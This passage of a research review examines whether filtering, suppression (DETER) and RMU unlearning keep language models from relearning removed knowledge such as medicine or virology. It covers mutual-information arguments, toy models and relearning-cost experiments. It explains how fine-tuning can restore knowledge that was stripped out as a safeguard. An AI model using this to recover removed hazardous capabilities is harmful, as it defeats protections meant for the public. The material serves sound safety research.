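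Model size affects the token count in two opposite ways. A larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given level, but its unfiltered baseline also knows more about the subject, which raises the level it has to reach. The faster learning may matter more on a loss that mostly reflects style, while the baseline's extra knowledge could matter more on detailed questions. Nobody has published relearning counts on such questions for filtered language models of several sizes. The filtered ESM-2 protein models also relearned what they had missed, but protein sequences have little style to learn.

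### Zero information and one training step

One might hope to replace these measurements with a proof. If a filter removed every trace of a subject, perhaps that alone would guarantee slow relearning. Deeb and Roger supply a definition of complete removal. A model has lost the founding year of the World Health Organization only if its weights would have come out the same, apart from chance, had the right answer been 1949 instead of 1948. In terms of mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about another:

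I(weights; answer) = 0

Complete filtering meets a similar condition. If training never uses the removed sample, and the retained data are independent of it, the weights can't depend on it either:

I(removed sample; weights) = 0

Real corpora rarely satisfy the second assumption, because they contain indirect evidence. Rosati and colleagues show that relearning can be fast even when both assumptions hold.

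Their simplest example has one weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs a·x. Filtering has left a at 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss and its slope are

loss = ½(a − 1)²

slope = a − 1 = −1 at a = 0

One step of size 1 against the slope moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. It could learn the task in one step because its input already contained the answer in a usable form. Similarly, a language model that has learned cell biology well may have most of what it needs to learn virology.

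A model with no information about the answer may relearn it in one step or never. Suppose the model now outputs a·b·x, with two weights a and b. At (a, b) = (0, 1) and at (0, 0), the output is always 0, so the two models behave identically and neither contains any information about the answer. One training step takes (0, 1) to (1, 1), which gives the correct output for every x. At (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so training never changes the weights.

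The reverse also happens, and a model can contain all the information and still relearn no faster than one with none. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and has to learn a secret number Y, which is either 1 or −1. Each training step moves the weight halfway to its target, and harmless examples have a target of 0. Relearning is complete when the loss, ½(weight − Y)², falls below 0.01. Rosati and colleagues' formula then gives:

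| Training before release | Weight | Does the weight reveal Y? | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y last | 0.5 × Y | Yes | 2 |
| Y, then three harmless examples | 0.0625 × Y | Yes | 3 |
| Never Y | 0 | No | 3 |

The weight in the middle row is tiny, but its sign still gives Y exactly. A relearning test can't distinguish this model from the one trained without Y.

Rosati and colleagues tested the same released models as O'Brien and colleagues, in a much shorter test, and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse without any change in either model's outputs. They accept that filtering can still slow relearning in practice, but argue that filtering alone can't guarantee it. A developer would also need to show how the weights respond to further training, which the amount of information in them doesn't determine.

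### Absence and obstruction in DETER

Suppression could slow relearning in two ways. It might remove medical knowledge the model picked up from documents the filter missed, or it might leave the weights in a state that makes medicine harder to learn. I call these absence and obstruction.

The shape of the relearning curves gives some support to the view that the knowledge is absent rather than blocked. With RMU, the medical loss drops steeply at first and approaches the filtered model's, as expected if training removes a block. With suppression, the loss falls gradually and stays above the filtered model's throughout. But a stronger block could also produce a gradual curve.

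The size of the effect is harder to explain by absence alone. The token-filtered model had also missed most of the medical words scattered through ordinary documents, yet the suppressed model needed nine times as much text to match the baseline. Damage to biology doesn't explain the difference either, because the token-filtered model had more of it. Before relearning, its loss on biology questions was 1.01 above the baseline's, compared with 0.59 for the suppressed model. The two models also ended relearning at about the same level on medical questions. If suppression had removed far more medical knowledge, the suppressed model would probably have remained behind.

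An experiment with the optimizer shows how misleading a high loss can be. The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, using running averages of earlier gradients. *DETER* normally keeps separate averages for pretraining and suppression. In models with 224 million parameters, sharing them had these effects:

| Averages | Added medical loss before relearning | Relearning cost relative to document filtering |
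|---|---|---|
| Separate | 8.11 | 3.35 times |
| Shared | 25.23 | 2.47 times |

The model with shared averages had a much higher loss on medicine but relearned it sooner. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few training steps, so that part came from blocked output rather than missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues saw a milder mismatch with their false biology papers, which often raised the filtered models' scores but seemed to slow their later learning of the subject slightly.

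The timing results also suggest that suppression works by obstruction. The 521-million-parameter model needed 16.0 times as much retraining text as one trained with document filtering alone when suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining, and 13.5 times as much when it began at the start, with the same number of suppression steps. If suppression mainly prevented learning, it should work better from the start, before the model has learned any medicine. Starting later may work better because less ordinary training follows to undo the obstruction. However, the difference is modest, and each result comes from a single pretraining run.

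Suppression also increased the training needed for relearning in a small model whose corpus still contained all the medical documents. A lack of medical text can't explain that increase, although gradient ascent might have prevented the model from learning much from those documents. *DETER* suggests that a larger model might have room to learn the medicine despite the suppression. It does not determine how much medical knowledge remains in any of its models, and proposes studying their representations to find out.

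Deeb and Roger's test could help settle the question. Researchers could train the suppressed model on some medical facts and test it on independent ones. If its accuracy on the untaught facts recovered, that would show the model had retained them and suppression had obstructed access to them. If accuracy didn't recover, researchers could compare how quickly the suppressed and token-filtered models learn newly invented medical facts. If the suppressed model learned these more slowly, suppression would be obstructing its learning, however little medical knowledge it had retained.
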